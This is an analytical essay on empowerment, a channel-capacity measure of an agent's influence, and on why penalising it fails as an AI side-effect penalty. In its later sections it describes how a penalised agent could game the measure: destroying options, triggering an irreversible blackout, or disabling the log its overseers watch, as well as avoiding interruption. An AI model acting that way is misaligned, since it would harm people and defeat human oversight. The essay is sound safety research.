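# Why channel-capacity measures of influence miss the significance of consequences

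## Empowerment and the proposal to penalise influence

Empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a piece of software, has over its surroundings. It is expressed in bits and is roughly the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could choose between. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures that have not been given a task. In 2016 a group of AI safety researchers considered penalising empowerment instead. A designer worried about what a machine might do could subtract empowerment from the machine's reward, which would give the machine a reason to avoid positions from which it could do damage.

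Empowerment counts outcomes without regard to what they are. The significance of a choice, as the term is used here, is how much the difference between its outcomes matters to someone affected by them. The formula for empowerment has no term for significance, and the reason goes back to communication theory, the mathematics from which the formula comes.

### Bits, noise and capacity

Claude Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the problem that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out to solve was how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. The solution starts from a measure of uncertainty. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

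$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. A yes-or-no event that happens one time in a hundred has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because a prediction that it won't happen will be right 99% of the time.

Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable tells you about another:

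$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone has seen $Y$.

Shannon's example shows why the subtraction takes this form. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. About 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. That uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, so the true rate is 919 bits a second. If the noise is so bad that half the digits arrive wrong, Shannon's formula gives a rate of zero, even though 500 digits a second are still correct, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

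Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the line. Channel capacity is the largest value it can reach over all ways of choosing the input, and so it belongs to the line alone:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Using both digits equally often is already the best policy for the noisy line above, so its capacity is 919 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, and that no coding can do so above it.

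Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." An engineer has to build a line that will work for whatever message is chosen, so what counts is the set of possible messages and their probabilities. A declaration of war and a birthday greeting need the same wire if they are equally long and equally likely. In the book version, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon and Weaver (1949) sorted communication problems into three levels: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the meaning the sender intended, and whether that meaning changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. The mathematics addressed the first problem, which was enough for a telephone company. Later theorists have tried to treat meaning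 mathematically too, for instance by counting only the correlations that a system needs in order to survive.

### The channel from actions to futures

Applying these ideas to agents requires a model of how agents act, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's problem is usually to find the policy that yields the most reward over time.

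In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed treating such a world as a communication line. The agent's actions are the signal sent, what its sensors register some steps later is the signal received, and the environment is the noisy wire in between. Empowerment is the capacity of that line. For an agent that starts in state $s$ and may take $n$ actions,

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s),$$

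where $A^n$ is the whole sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the state, or the sensor reading, at the end of it. The reward has dropped out. Only the transition probabilities remain. Two decades on, the primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives essentially the same formula.

In a deterministic world the capacity reduces to something one can count on a map. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one end state, so nothing about the end state remains uncertain once the sequence is known, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the end state. That entropy is greatest when the agent spreads its choices so that every reachable state is equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive it, the result is

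$$E_n(s) = \log_2(\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps}).$$

Klyubin and his co-authors calculated empowerment for an agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an infinite square grid. In one step the agent can reach 5 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. There are 25 two-step sequences, but sequences that end in the same cell count only once. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

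They then added a box, which blocks some paths if it is too heavy to move. Empowerment near the immovable box drops slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the original definition counts only influence that the agent can sense. Many later applications give the agent's sensors full access to the state, so this restriction makes no difference in them. The contents of the box don't affect any of these figures.

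Empowerment is maximised over ways of choosing actions because assuming that the agent picks at random can understate its influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it picks uniformly, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.08 bits, close to the score of an agent with no influence, even though it can choose to reach either state. The maximum, which is the channel capacity, is exactly one bit, reached when the hundredth action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest.

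The gap can widen with the time horizon. Another of their examples has three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can never leave. From a neighbouring state, the agent can bring about either of two distinct outcomes at every horizon, and capacity reflects this. Under uniform choice, the effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because so many of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap.

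Finding the maximum can take a lot of computing time. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts from uniform probabilities and repeatedly shifts weight towards action sequences whose outcomes differ most from the rest. It has to consider every sequence, and an agent that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has almost ten million of them.

Empowerment describes what an agent could do from its current position, so a gentle agent and a vicious one with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment. To measure behaviour, researchers can skip the maximisation and compute the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows. This quantity is called effective empowerment, and researchers can estimate it from what an agent has done. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), it is higher for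 agents with more mastery over their environment.

One weakness of the 2005 definition is that the agent commits to its whole action sequence in advance. Salge and his co-authors guessed in 2013 that allowing feedback would change little in most scenarios, but it does matter where outcomes are noisy and mistakes are irreversible. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) replaces fixed sequences with policies that react to what the agent observes. In its test case, the agent starts at one end of a narrow bridge over water, with open ground on the far side. Falling in is fatal, and wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Fixed-sequence empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge, because most fixed sequences end in the water, so an agent that tries to increase it stays on the near side. When the agent can react to feedback,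 empowerment rises steadily across the bridge.

The two versions are equal in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one the new quantity also includes some of the noise's effects, because it counts the states observed along the way as well as the actions taken. Tiomkin and colleagues note this but keep the formula because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can solve it.

### A drive that needs no task

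Everyone in this field wanted agents to have more empowerment. They reasoned that money, social rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello all help in the same way, by leaving more moves open. Klyubin and his co-authors summed this up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their biological motive was that natural selection gives an individual very little feedback during its life, some of it fatal. A drive towards states with many options could guide an animal where it has not yet evolved a specific instinct.

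The 2013 survey illustrates the point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it might improve their lives. The survey also points out that when an agent has zero empowerment, none of its actions has an effect it would notice. From this perspective that amounts to being dead, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids death without being told to.

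Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a textbook control problem, in which the designer normally tells the controller to keep the pole upright. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) gave their system only empowerment to maximise. Jung and his co-authors, who extended the method to continuous states and to agents that learn how their world works as they go, report that following empowerment leads an agent to balance the pole from a wide range of starting positions. They also computed empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. Although nobody had rewarded deliveries, empowerment rises around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard, around the destination, because the taxi has an extra action available at those places.

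One obvious limit, which Salge and colleagues point out, is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state you want it to reach if that state offers few options.

Leaving meaning out is an advantage for a drive of this kind, because the same drive has to work for a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a robot, and so cannot include a list of what each of them values. Klyubin and colleagues' main reason for using information theory was that the measure does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states.

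### Side effects and the ability to cause them

Safety researchers came to empowerment from a different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things that nobody thought to list. An agent whose reward covers only one aspect of a large world is in effect indifferent to everything else, so it may cause a great deal of disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

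One general remedy is to charge the agent for changing things. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the reward to discourage side effects:

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is some baseline state, $d$ is a distance between states, and $\lambda$ sets how much the designer is willing to pay for caution. Each ingredient has its difficulties. If the baseline is the state in which the robot started, the robot will resist every change, including the ones that other people make. A better baseline is the state the world would have reached had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" may be far from harmless for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. And the distance depends on how one describes the world. On one description a spinning fan is a constant environment, and on another it is always changing. Impact penalties are still in use as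 a family, which *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) characterises by their penalty on deviation from a baseline.

An impact penalty of this sort applies to change that has happened. Amodei and his co-authors also wanted to penalise the ability to cause side effects, which is the purpose of a power penalty. In their example, a cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronic equipment. They would rather it stayed out, even if it has no plan to use the water there, because it has put itself in a position where one stumble or software error could cause expensive damage. If the robot carries the bucket in and out without spilling, it changes almost nothing, so an impact penalty would add very little for the trip.

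A second motive for penalising power is the concern that a machine's goals may be wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument that because power is useful for many different goals, AI systems with a wide variety of goals would have reason to seek it, and some might do so at humanity's expense. The argument is contested, but if it is even roughly right, a penalty on power has an advantage over a penalty on particular harms, because the designer need not know which wrong goal the system has.

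In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. Oberman measures the AI's power by how far it could move the world from the course the person would otherwise have taken, and holds that destructive capacity "correctly counts as power" in such a measure. The person's own power is defined differently, as what they can still secure for themselves whatever the adviser says. Oberman mentions empowerment as one of several ways to reduce the futures open to an agent to a single number.

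It was the best-known such number in 2016, and Amodei and his co-authors considered it for the job. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with the key has more, because within a few steps it can be outside and affecting things. Agents that maximise empowerment pick up keys. Reverse the sign,

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, E_n(s_t),$$

and the agent has a reason to leave the key where it is, and perhaps the bucket too, without anybody having written down a list of dangerous objects. The same paper warns at once that the idea "as written would not quite work": a button that cuts power to a million homes scores only one bit, while a bystander who writes down the agent's every move pushes the score to its maximum. The authors were nonetheless encouraged that so simple a measure could capture so general a notion of influence, and they suggested looking for variants.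 Other researchers have kept the plus sign and changed the beneficiary, and reward an AI for the empowerment of the people it serves.

A designer who adds the penalty wants fewer disasters within the agent's reach. The penalty lowers the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, and the formula's inventors deliberately designed it so that it doesn't matter which outcomes those are. Because the measure ignores what outcomes mean, penalising it may not achieve what the designer wants.

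## Why bits of control do not measure the size of an effect

An agent that faces the power-cut button has two actions, and that alone limits its score. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so

$$I(A;S') \le H(A) \le \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $S'$ is the state that follows. With two actions the ceiling is one bit, whatever happens after the press. A million homes go dark, but they go dark together. If nothing except the button can cut their power, anyone who looks at one home knows the state of the other 999,999, and checking the rest of the city would add no information about what the agent did.

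Amodei and colleagues raised the button as an objection to their own proposal. They explained that empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact." An agent has precise control if it can pick one outcome out of many and reliably get it. A lamp dimmer with 1,024 settings gives its owner ten bits of control over one lamp, ten times as many as the button gives.

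The table gives the empowerment of an agent in five situations, next to the worst outcome within its reach.

| What the agent can do | Empowerment | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a lamp on or off | 1 bit | One dark room |
| Press a button that cuts power to a million homes, or leave it alone | 1 bit | A million dark homes |
| Do the same with a button that works half the time | 0.32 bits | A million dark homes |
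| Switch each of a million homes on or off separately | 1,000,000 bits | A million dark homes |
| Type 100 characters while someone copies them down | 500 bits | A page of typing |

### Scoring the button and the scribe

An operator who can switch each home separately can choose among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns of light and dark, which amounts to a million bits of control. The worst pattern is the one that leaves every home dark, and the button can produce that too. The other 999,999 bits let the operator choose which homes lose power, for example to spare the hospitals or single out an enemy, but they don't make the worst case any worse.

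The typist example adds numbers to the bystander example of Amodei and colleagues. A keyboard with 32 keys allows five bits per keystroke, so 100 keystrokes allow at most 500 bits. Because the scribe copies everything down, each of the $32^{100}$ possible sequences leaves a different page behind, and the agent's empowerment is the full 500 bits. If somebody wired one of the keys to the power grid, the agent's empowerment would still be 500 bits, because that is the maximum the keystrokes allow. A software agent whose commands all go into a permanent log also has maximum empowerment, whatever else its commands do.

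Empowerment, as its inventors defined it, covers only what the agent's own sensors register. This is still a common choice. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses the sensor reading unless it specifies otherwise. This definition would exclude the scribe's notebook if the agent could not look at it later, but it would also give the button zero bits if the agent sat in a windowless room with its own generator and never found out that the city was dark.

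The unreliable button needs a little more mathematics. Suppose that the power never fails unless the agent presses, and that a press fails to work with probability $p$. Information theorists call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram, and *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) gives its capacity as

$$C = \log_2\!\left(1 + (1-p)\,p^{\,p/(1-p)}\right).$$

For $p = 1/2$ this is $\log_2(5/4)$, or about 0.32 bits. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.11Z*, from an online course in communications engineering, derives the same number. The agent sends the most information by pressing 40% of the time. The power then fails 20% of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Of these, 0.4 bits are uncertainty about whether a press will work, and the remaining 0.322 are information about the agent's choice. The expected harm of a press has fallen by half, from a million homes to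 500,000, while the score has fallen by about two-thirds.

A conversion table could not correct this, because capacity can rank two buttons in the wrong order even when they threaten the same million homes. Suppose the first button is connected to a reliable grid that never fails on its own, and a press causes a blackout one time in a hundred. Its capacity is 0.0053 bits, and a press cuts power to 10,000 homes in expectation. The second button is connected to a decrepit grid, where a press raises the chance of a blackout from 46% to 54%. That press cuts power to 80,000 more homes in expectation, but the button's capacity is only 0.0046 bits. The first button has the higher capacity because capacity depends on how good the evidence of a press is. A blackout on the reliable grid proves that the agent pressed the button, but a blackout on the decrepit grid is weak evidence because blackouts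 are common there either way.

### The same matrix with different stakes

Behind the button and the lamp there is a general result, and the proof is short. Everything that enters the calculation of capacity is in the channel matrix $W$, a table with one row for each action and one column for each outcome, where the entry $W(s'\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s'$. Written out in full, the mutual information is

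$$I(A;S') = \sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} W(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{W(s'\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,W(s'\mid b)}.$$

The formula uses the outcome $s'$ only as an index to a column of $W$. Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one renaming of the outcomes, and let $W'$ be the matrix with its columns renamed, so that $W'(\pi(s')\mid a) = W(s'\mid a)$. Putting $W'$ into the formula produces the same terms in a different order. Renaming therefore does not change the sum for any way of choosing actions, so it does not change the maximum, which is the capacity. This property is called relabelling invariance, and a measure that has it cannot depend on which outcome is which.

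Flipping a switch turns on a lamp in a house, and pressing a button cuts power to a million homes in a city. Leaving either one alone changes nothing. The matrices for the switch and the button differ only in the name of one outcome, "lamp on" or "a million homes dark," so both have a capacity of one bit. No function $f$ that turns capacity into a measure of stakes, whether by squaring it, applying a threshold or in any other way, can rank the button above the switch, because that would require $f(1) > f(1)$.

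Renaming an outcome changes nothing in the world, so a good measure should not depend on the names. But the button and the lamp switch have different effects, and their matrices are identical once the outcome names are removed. A measure that depends only on an unlabelled matrix must therefore give both devices the same score. To distinguish them, it needs another input, such as a number for how bad each outcome is or a distance between outcomes.

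A more detailed comparison of the two channels would not help either. Shannon proposed one, which Zhang and Tepedelenlioğlu (2013) develop further in *Analytical and Numerical Characterizations of Shannon Ordering for Discrete Memoryless Channels*. One channel includes another if an engineer could imitate the second by randomising the inputs and outputs of the first. The first then has at least as large a capacity, and any code for the second has a counterpart for the first with the same rate and no more errors. Two channels that differ only in the names of their inputs and outputs include each other, and Zhang and Tepedelenlioğlu prove that, under some technical conditions, no other pairs do. The button and the lamp switch differ only in these names, so they are equal in this ordering too.

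### Good outcomes and bad ones

An agent can replace a good outcome with a bad one without changing its empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses a penalty on any loss of empowerment compared with a baseline. If the agent makes one state unreachable but makes another reachable, the number of reachable states stays the same and the agent is not penalized. In the paper's example, a robot replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same, in which case it would not be penalized for destroying the vase.

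Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, wanted to tune devices such as prosthetic limbs without asking users what they were trying to do. One option was to maximise the user's influence, measured as the information that flows from commands to the next state of the world. They rejected this as insufficient because shuffling the keys on a keyboard leaves that information unchanged. Each key still produces one character, but anyone who has learned the usual layout will type nonsense.

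Their solution was to add the information that flows in the other direction, from the state of the world to the user's commands. People who find an interface confusing press keys more erratically, so a shuffled keyboard should score lower on this term. The two terms sum to the mutual information between the command and the pair of states before and after it. Reddy and colleagues tested the combined score on data from earlier experiments in which people typed with their eyes, steered a simulated robot arm or played a spacecraft-landing video game. It predicted how well users did in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

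In one set of data from the spacecraft game, the correlation was at first strongly negative. A software assistant prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence over the next instant but increased it over the rest of the game, since a crashed player has no influence. The correlation turned positive when the researchers instead measured influence on the end of the game. The choice of time horizon can also cause problems for empowerment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes a small environment in which the empowerment score keeps changing with whether the number of steps is odd or even.

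Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people move a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the software had secretly rotated. An algorithm searched for the rotation with the highest information score. The score tracked performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across users and rotations. But the search tended to end at either the normal setting or a 180-degree rotation, which reversed every movement. Users coped quite well with the reversed mouse, and one described imagining the opposite of the usual movement.

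I would expect that to be why the score did so well: the user was in the loop and could undo the swap.

 A controller with fixed wiring cannot undo it.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, built a pair of such controllers. The challenge is a fair coin flip, and the controller succeeds if its response matches the coin. The signal passes through a sensor that misreads the coin 10% of the time, an internal link from sensor to action that makes an error 5% of the time, and an actuator that fails 10% of the time. One controller tries to match the coin. The other is identical except that it inverts every action, like a thermostat wired backwards that heats a hot room.

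Inverting a binary signal loses no information, so both controllers transmit 0.531 bits through the sensor, 0.714 through the internal link and 0.531 through the actuator. LuValle and colleagues combine these numbers into a single score, which is 0.758 for both controllers. The corrective controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the inverted one 21.2%. A controller that ignores the coin and acts at random has a combined score of zero but succeeds half the time, more often than the inverted controller. Less noise widens the gap between the corrective and inverted controllers, and with no noise the corrective one always succeeds and the inverted one always fails.

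The same paper proves that information is nonetheless necessary for success. If a controller's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, every link must carry at least $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. A controller that succeeds 90% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits in each link. The theorem assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, that no single response does better than chance, and that the signal has no other route to the outcome. Under the same assumptions, a saboteur who wants the response to be wrong 90% of the time also needs at least 0.53 bits in each link.

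LuValle and colleagues conclude that a link is missing between the mechanism and some independently specified requirement. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves related results about people's goals, including one in which an interface scrambles those goals.

### Distance, bystanders and intentions

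Bits do not measure how far apart outcomes are, even when all the outcomes are harmless. Robotics researchers ran into this problem in unsupervised skill discovery, where a robot develops its own set of behaviours. The robot receives a random code and is rewarded if an observer can work out the code from the states it visits, which amounts to maximising the mutual information between codes and states. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that tiny differences between states are enough to reach the maximum. For example, a simulated robot called Ant can hold its joints at a slightly different angle for each code. Sixteen poses give four bits, as do sixteen destinations spread across a field, and training is likely to find the poses because they are easier to learn. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same criticism and lists several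 methods that reward distance instead.

Severity can vary without affecting capacity. Suppose pressing the button causes either a one-minute outage or a one-month outage, depending on a coin toss. The capacity is still one bit, because either outage shows that the button was pressed. It would also be one bit if the longer outage lasted a decade.

Measuring the information in each affected part separately gets closer to the size of an effect. LuValle and colleagues also study cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and measure what happens when they flip one cell. The flip may change many other cells, but the whole pattern carries at most one bit about it. They therefore calculate the information in each affected cell and average the results, though they warn that the average is not a joint mutual information. Similarly, adding up the information for each home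 gives a million bits for the button, a million for the operator with separate switches and one for the lamp, which matches the order of the worst cases. But this total doesn't reflect how much each change matters, so a device that shifted a million grains of dust would also get a million.

The agent's score also leaves out the people in those homes, because empowerment is calculated separately for each agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how an assistant's actions change the empowerment of its user and of a bystander. It identifies actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's, and an assistant that takes such actions often enough leaves the bystander worse off overall. In the blackout, every household that could turn a lamp on and off loses one bit, so a million households lose a million bits between them. Adding up these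 losses would reveal the blackout, which the agent's own score does not show, but it would not distinguish a household that lost a lamp from one that lost a ventilator, because each loses one bit.

Finally, capacity does not depend on whether the agent would ever press the button. Salge and colleagues stress that the policy that achieves the maximum is not the one the agent will follow. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* likewise calls empowerment a measure of "possibility, not actual reward" and treats it as a property of the body and its surroundings, regardless of the controller.

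Effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual policy, is no better a guide to harm. An agent that presses the button once in a million opportunities has an effective empowerment of about 0.00002 bits. An agent that never presses it and an agent that always presses it both have zero, because the outcome conveys no information about an action that was already certain.

Leaving intentions out of a power penalty is partly deliberate, as with the cleaning robot and its bucket. The drawback is that the penalty also counts harmless options. Amodei and colleagues mention that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

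### What a low score can guarantee

Amodei and colleagues did not think their counterexamples made the approach hopeless, and they had some reason. In many ordinary settings, an agent with more options can also do more damage. A robot that picks up a key can also break more things. The correlations that Reddy and colleagues found are evidence that an information score can be a useful guide when people use an interface for their own purposes. In the button and scribe cases, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to their importance, but a designer who knew that all outcomes mattered about equally could reasonably count them.

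A score of exactly zero is also informative. It means that every row of the channel matrix is the same, so the agent's choice makes no difference to the probability of any outcome in the model, good or bad. Slightly above zero, a weaker guarantee holds. Let $D$ be the difference in harm between the worst outcome and the best. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates information to differences in probability, implies that the expected harm of any two actions differs by at most

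$$D\sqrt{2\ln 2 \cdot C},$$

where $C$ is the capacity in bits. So capacity does limit harm, provided that the designer already knows $D$, which is not in the channel matrix.

The limit is too strict to be of much practical use, though. To guarantee that the agent's choice changes the expected number of dark homes by no more than 1,000 out of a million, the designer would have to keep capacity below about 0.0000007 bits. A robot that can reliably switch on a lamp has more than a million times that capacity.

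## What an agent does when its empowerment is penalised

A reinforcement-learning agent looks for the course of action with the highest total reward, so the effect of a penalty depends on where it moves the highest total. With a penalty on empowerment, the total over a run is

$$\sum_t \big[R(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,E_n(s_t)\big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward the agent loses per bit of empowerment. Because empowerment is a logarithm, the agent loses an extra $\beta$ whenever the number of outcomes it can reach doubles, whether from one to two or from a million to two million.

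### Two rooms

Suppose a robot can do its job in either of two rooms and must stay all day in the one it enters, working from a fixed spot. In the lamp room, it can reach the switches of six lamps, and at each step it can flip one switch or do nothing. In the control room, it can reach the button that cuts power to a million homes, and it cannot turn the power back on. The robot gets 10 points for doing the job in the lamp room and 8 in the control room, which is more cramped. The designer measures empowerment six steps ahead and, for simplicity, penalises it once, when the robot enters a room.

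Both rooms are deterministic, so empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) also proves. The agent can produce any of the $2^6 = 64$ lamp patterns within six steps, so the lamp room scores 6 bits. The control room has two possible outcomes, so it scores 1 bit.

| $\beta$ | Lamp room, $10 - 6\beta$ | Control room, $8 - \beta$ | The robot's choice |
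|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Lamp room |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | Lamp room |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Either |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | Control room |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | Control room |

Without a penalty, the robot works among the lamps. It stays there under a small penalty, but goes to the control room, where the button is, for any $\beta$ above 0.4. A more cautious designer would set $\beta$ higher, which would only strengthen the robot's preference for the control room.

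The result depends on the harmless room having more options than the dangerous one. If the control room had a separate switch for each home, the same penalty would keep the robot out. According to *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the intuition behind penalising empowerment is that an agent with greater control tends to have larger side effects. Where that tendency holds, the penalty favours actions with smaller side effects.

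Even then, because empowerment is logarithmic, penalising it gives the robot little reason to give up a dangerous option. Suppose the button is in the lamp room and the robot perceives only which lights are on. Pressing the button darkens the lamps along with the city, so it adds one outcome to the existing 64 and raises empowerment from 6 bits to 6.02. Giving up the button would lower the robot's score by only 0.02 bits, while giving up one lamp would lower it by 0.98, more than forty times as much. A robot trying to lower its score will therefore give up the lamps first.

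Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding," meaning the way engineers divide behaviour into separate actions. In the original lamp room, the robot can flip any one of the six switches or none, so one step has seven possible outcomes and the one-step score is 2.81 bits. If an engineer adds a command that sets all six lamps to any pattern at once, the score rises to 6 bits, although the robot could already produce every pattern in a few more steps.

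### Getting rid of options

The robot can also lower its empowerment by destroying things. In a version of the vase example from Amodei and colleagues, suppose a robot can stand a vase in any of ten places or smash it, and can do nothing with the pieces. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach 11 outcomes, so its empowerment is 3.46 bits. After the vase is smashed, only one outcome remains and its empowerment is zero. If the designer deducts 0.1 points per bit at every step, smashing the vase avoids a penalty of almost 35 points over a hundred steps. Locking the vase away permanently would avoid the same penalty, but the robot has no reason to prefer that unless it is quicker.

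The same reasoning applies to the button in the control room if the robot is penalised at every step instead of once at the door. Until the robot presses the button, two outcomes are possible and it is penalised for one bit at each step. After a press, only one outcome is left, the power stays off, and the robot incurs no penalty for the rest of the day. A penalty intended to discourage the robot from being able to cause a blackout therefore gives it an incentive to cause one.

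An agent can also lower its penalty by avoiding being watched. The scribe who copied down 100 keystrokes added 500 bits to the typist's empowerment, so the penalty rewards an agent for working out of sight or disabling the log of its commands, even if its designer relies on that log to catch misbehaviour. The agent has no reason to erase old entries, because empowerment measures only what its future actions can change.

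The designer could leave the log out of the states that count. But somebody may act on what the log contains, and then the agent can do harm through a channel that the penalty doesn't cover. Most tasks also require influence over something. A robot that writes 100-character labels needs those 500 bits to do its job. The designer could penalise influence only over the parts of the world that the task doesn't involve. That would exempt the labels, but within those parts the button would still count as one bit.

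One advantage of the penalty is that it weakens an agent's motive to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is switched off controls nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test worlds, including a warehouse where the agent must pass through a corridor cell to reach its goal. In that cell it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode, but it can take a detour to step on a button that disables the interruption. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step, for up to 100 steps, so the detour raises its average score by roughly 70 points. Disabling the interruption also raises the agent's empowerment, because it can then reach the far side of the corridor reliably, so a penalty would count against the detour. But Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption,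 and a large enough penalty would make the agent seek it.

*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) instead adds empowerment to the reward for the sake of safety, on the grounds that an agent with many possible futures can still act to prevent a bad one. In its test, the agent is a ball in a box with two tunnels, choosing between a short, dangerous path to the goal and a longer, safer one. The bonus could shift the agent's preference towards the longer path, whereas a penalty would give it an extra reason to take the short one. The bonus is meant to protect the agent and the penalty to protect everyone else, but the two can't always be separated, because a car that has lost its steering has very little empowerment and is a danger to others as well as itself.

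### How far ahead to count

Someone also has to choose $n$, the number of steps ahead at which empowerment counts outcomes. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, objects that this choice is arbitrary and ignores how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The choice can matter a great deal, because if the robot needs seven steps to reach and press the button, a six-step measure leaves out the blackout.

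Lengthening the horizon doesn't always make the empowerment score converge, because the score can alternate between odd and even horizons. For example, suppose a shuttle starts at a depot and must repeatedly travel to one of three stations and then straight back. Its empowerment is 1.58 bits over an odd number of steps, because it can end at any of the three stations, and zero bits over an even number, because it must end at the depot.

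If the agent can always stand still, and the world is deterministic and has finitely many states, the limit exists, but it would make a bad penalty. Over a long enough horizon, empowerment becomes the logarithm of the number of states the agent can ever reach. A step the agent can retrace leaves that number unchanged, because the same states can be reached from either end. An irreversible step always lowers it, because the agent can no longer reach the state it left. A penalty on long-horizon empowerment therefore rewards irreversible acts and nothing else. It would not even discourage a robot from picking up a key it could put down again, because the robot could already eventually reach the world outside the door.

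Empowerment also misses some kinds of control because it measures influence over one moment at a time. Turner and colleagues give an example of two starting states with equal empowerment at every horizon, but only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a final state independently.

A traveller's day has the same structure. On one route, the traveller can have lunch in either of two towns and then sleep in either of two hotels. On the other, the lunch town determines the hotel. Both routes offer two possible places at lunchtime and two at night, so empowerment is one bit at each point, even though only the first route allows every combination of town and hotel.

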